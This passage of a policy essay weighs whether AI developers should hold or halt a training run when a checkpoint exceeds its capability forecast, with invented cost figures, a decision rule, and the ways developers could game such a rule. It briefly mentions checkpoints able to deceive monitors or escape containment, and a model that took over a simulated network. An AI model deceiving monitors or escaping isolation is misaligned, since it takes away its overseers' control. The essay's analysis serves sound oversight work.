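| 0.58 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 0.73 | 2.2 | 61% |

Which row applies depends on why scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and scores rise together because developers do all of that work at once. An unexpected jump in mathematics would be a serious warning about cyberattack ability in the deep world, but nearly irrelevant to it in the contingent one.

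The evidence is mixed. The same analysis found a second, weaker pattern in the scores, typical of Claude models at the time, which were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Its author took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the general component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. The 64% comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence. By contrast, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, found that one number per model predicts most benchmark scores well, despite some specialisation.

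A model that is strong in one area can be weak in another. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave models 85 visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops, on which three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which was very strong at reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. Ability can also be uneven within cyberattack. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that first took over AISI's 32-step network failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site, where it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part rather than the industrial machinery.

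But Mythos Preview is also the best example of a dangerous skill developing alongside useful ones. Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to build exploits, and attributes the skill to general improvements in areas such as code and reasoning. The company regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source software and grades the worst crash on a five-step scale. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

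An unexpected gain in programming is much better evidence of a gain in exploit-building than a gain in chess would be. The cause of the jump also matters. If the developer had just added many chess games to the training data, an improvement in chess is probably limited to chess. If scores on several unrelated benchmarks beat their forecasts at the same checkpoint, something more general has probably changed, and the developer can check for this in results already on file. The developer can then run dangerous-capability tests, which directly measure skills that the jump can only suggest. Indirect evidence is then needed mainly for skills that nobody knows how to test.

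A jump in a dangerous skill needs no such inference, though some people doubt that even this implies much harm. Epoch AI reports the objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. That is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about a half-trained checkpoint, which may lack the safeguards companies add before release.

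### What stopping the run changes

A halt prevents further capability gains and, in RL, stops the model from taking actions in its training tasks, but it does not prevent misuse or theft of the checkpoint that caused the alarm. Limits on use and tighter security reduce those risks, and the developer can impose both without stopping the run.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that a company's research can be dangerous even if the company never builds or uses a dangerous model, because someone could steal its methods. Stopping one run doesn't protect those methods. If a new training technique caused the jump, a description of it may be as useful to a rival as the checkpoint.

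Stopping one run also does not slow a company's research much. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A halt after a surprising checkpoint therefore has to be justified by the harm it prevents from that particular run, because it does little to slow AI in general.

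### A rule for deciding

The choice comes down to a comparison. Let p be the chance that the hazard is real, H the extra harm expected from continuing for a time T if it is, and C the cost of stopping for that time. The developer should stop if

p × H > C

H covers only the harm that stopping would prevent. Theft of the existing checkpoint doesn't count, since a halt leaves it just as likely.

In an invented example, a three-day hold costs $15 million, and continuing for those three days with a real hazard would add $200 million of expected harm. An open-ended halt turns out to last 60 days and costs $600 million, twice as much per day, because products are delayed and rivals gain ground. Continuing for those 60 days with a real hazard would add $2 billion of expected harm. That is only ten times the three-day figure, though the period is twenty times as long, because staff could improve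 the safeguards in the meantime. The hold is worthwhile if p, the probability that the hazard is real, is above 7.5%, and the halt is worthwhile if p is above 30%.

We can take p from the earlier example, where a checkpoint had a 14% chance of being hazardous after one alarm and a 57% chance after a second, independent one. If the second set of tests had raised no alarm, the chance would have fallen to 3.5%.

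| Evidence | Chance of hazard | Harm prevented by a three-day hold costing $15 million | Harm prevented by a 60-day halt costing $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 14% | $28 million | $280 million |
| Two alarms | 57% | $114 million | $1,140 million |
| One alarm, then a clear result | 3.5% | $7 million | $70 million |

One alarm justifies the hold but not the halt. The hold gives the developer time to run the second set of tests and decide from the results whether to halt or resume. Three days would be enough to rerun automated benchmarks with fresh questions, but not to complete most bottleneck assessments.

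The result depends heavily on H, which is the hardest number to estimate. If continuing for three days would add less than about $107 million of expected harm, even the hold is a mistake after a single alarm. If it would add more than about $3.3 billion, the developer should hold after every set of tests, including those that raise no alarm, because 4 of the 886 checkpoints without an alarm in the earlier example were hazardous. An alarm changes the decision only when H is between those figures. Someone who thinks a frontier run could cause a catastrophe within days should therefore want a rule that keeps runs stopped until someone has argued that they are safe, because a rule about jumps would be far too weak.

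A surprise in a harmless skill raises p, the chance of hazard, by less. The tests in the example were eight times as likely to raise an alarm at a hazardous checkpoint as at a safe one. If an unexpected mathematics score is only twice as likely at a hazardous checkpoint, p rises from 2% to about 4%. A hold would then prevent $8 million of expected harm but cost $15 million, so the developer should run the dangerous-capability tests at once and let training continue in the meantime.

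Limits on use also change the answer, because they lower H. If moving an RL run to isolated machines would prevent 60% of the extra harm, a hold after one alarm would prevent only $11 million of harm and would no longer be worth its cost. So it makes sense to apply the inexpensive limits first, then ask whether stopping is still justified. In pretraining, H for three days is probably small even without these limits, because the model isn't acting on anything.

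### What a delay costs

Developers do not publish the daily cost of an idle run, so there is little public evidence on C. As a rough estimate, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, or $14.4 million for a three-day hold.

This calculation overstates the loss if the company can use the chips for something else. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies shift computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety work. In its invented example, a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for customers cuts the research share to 19% and raises the customer share to 51%. A company with more demand than it can serve could recover much of the cost of a long halt this way. For a three-day hold, moving the work may not be worthwhile, so the calculation is probably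 closer to the truth.

Ground lost to rivals is harder to estimate. Lifland's figure of two or three days suggests that a company loses little by delaying one run for six weeks if its research continues. But six weeks without a new model could do much more commercial harm, and a halt twice as long would probably do more than twice the harm.

### The case for stopping early

Before a run, developers choose the isolation, monitoring and security that suit the model they expect. If a checkpoint is far more capable than forecast, they chose those safeguards for a weaker model. This argument applies to skills that bear on the safeguards, such as hacking, deceiving monitors or doing research unaided. A surprise can therefore matter even if the model has crossed no capability threshold, because isolation that would contain the forecast model may not contain the actual one.

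The other main argument is that a developer can end a pause but can't undo some harms, such as a model spreading to computers outside the company. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, particularly emphasizes having the option to stop, which he calls "building the brakes". He names three things that make AI development safer: safety progress, good risk evaluation, and the ability to restrain development when necessary. Under this scheme, a failed forecast is a failure of risk evaluation, so the developer has to rely more on the ability to restrain development.

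Westover compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. He adds that rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, and that a sudden stop leaves little time to reach international agreements. These are reasons to act before the danger is certain, but they don't show that an unexpected jump should be the trigger. Westover thinks recent incidents already justify slowing down, whatever the next checkpoint scores.

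The time gained by a halt is also more useful than it once was. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about how advanced AI goes wrong, whereas they can learn a great deal from current models. During a halt, researchers can study the very checkpoint that surprised them.

### The case against

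The most immediate objection to stopping at once is the risk of false alarms. In the earlier example, 86% of single alarms came from safe checkpoints. Carlsmith, who supports restraint in general, warns that badly calibrated restraint can cause a backlash without making anyone safer. If a company stopped its largest run six times over false alarms, its staff and investors would probably be less willing to stop a seventh time. This is a strong reason to keep the first response short.

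Progress that goes unused during a halt can take effect all at once afterward, as it can when a limit on loss ends. Larsen and colleagues note that different ways of slowing down leave different things unused: better training methods, spare computing power, or finished models that nobody is allowed to use yet. If a surprising jump triggers a 60-day halt, and researchers improve their methods during it and apply all the improvements when the run resumes, the next checkpoint is likely to jump too. A three-day hold would leave far fewer improvements to apply at once. After a longer halt, the developer could resume with the old method, make a new forecast before each change, and test more often for a while.

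Some critics object to open-ended halts but accept slower progress. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) calls it a "blunder" to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, and prefers adjusting the speed to how well security and institutions are coping. Amodei rejects pausing partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Both arguments concern AI development as a whole. Rivals could hardly exploit a three-day hold on one run, though they could exploit a halt with no agreed conditions for restarting.

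Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. On this view, a checkpoint beating its forecast by a few points is little guide to when anyone will feel the consequences, and the effort put into halting would often do more good if it went into patching software and preparing hospitals, banks and governments.

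This argument is persuasive for effects that depend on adoption, such as changes in employment or medicine. It is less persuasive for an agent that escapes from a training run, because an attacker can do damage without its victims having to reorganise first. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, so their view is compatible with a short hold. It mainly counts against relying on a halt instead of better defences.

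### How a surprise rule changes behaviour

This assumes the forecast is honest, but a rule that stops a run for beating its forecast gives the developer a reason to forecast high. Suppose the honest forecast for a checkpoint is 30 points with a typical error of 5, and a hold begins when the score exceeds the forecast by more than 2.3 times the typical error. The limit is then 41.5. If the developer forecasts 45 instead, the limit rises to 56.5. If the developer keeps the forecast at 30 but reports a typical error of 15, the limit rises to 64.5.

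The rule also gives developers a considerable incentive to test less often. In the earlier example of a sound run, testing five checkpoints instead of 20 cuts the chance of at least one false alarm from 87% to about 40%. The developer saves money and avoids interruptions, but loses most of the early warning that the rule was meant to provide. Testing with weak prompts and tools would have a similar effect. Westover makes a related complaint about rules that block a model only after an assessor judges it dangerous. He says they discourage companies from running tasks where models might behave badly, such as cyber tests, and so create a false sense of security.

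Developers may also move their effort to whatever the rule leaves out, as they may under limits on pretraining loss. This could happen, for example, if the rule covers only a fixed list of benchmarks.

One remedy is to make developers register each forecast with an outside party before the test and then score it for accuracy. The scoring method must reward honesty about both the forecast f and its error e. The logarithmic score does this. Leaving out a constant, for an observed result x it is

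score = −ln e − (x − f)² / (2e²)

A higher score is better. If the developer really expects 30 with an error of 5, an honest forecast scores −2.1 on average. Forecasting 45 with the same error scores −6.6, and forecasting 30 with an error of 15 scores −2.8. Exaggerating the error lowers the score only slightly, so the exaggeration would take many forecasts to detect.

A poor score must also have consequences for the developer, or the company will prefer it to a $15 million hold. Combining the surprise rule with a capability threshold helps. In the earlier test of exploit-building, safeguards had to be ready once a model reached 44.3 points. If that requirement also applied to forecasts, a developer who predicted 45 to avoid a surprise would have to prepare those safeguards before the run reached that level. And if the safety buffer grows with past errors in either direction, repeated high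 forecasts would lower the threshold further.

To prevent developers from skipping tests, the rule can set the testing schedule in advance, by computing power and number of RL steps, and treat a missed test as an alarm. Larsen and Dean propose logging every job on a company's chips and having an independent auditor verify the totals. Such a log could be used to check whether the scheduled tests took place and whether a run that was supposed to stop did.

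A developer also has much less to gain by hiding a first surprise if it leads only to limits on use and a short hold for retesting than if it leads to an open-ended halt. Outside evaluators working inside the company could make their own forecasts from the same data, which would expose an inflated forecast from the developer sooner than a record built up over several runs. They would need the results of smaller training runs, because without them their forecasts would often be less accurate than even an exaggerated one from the developer.
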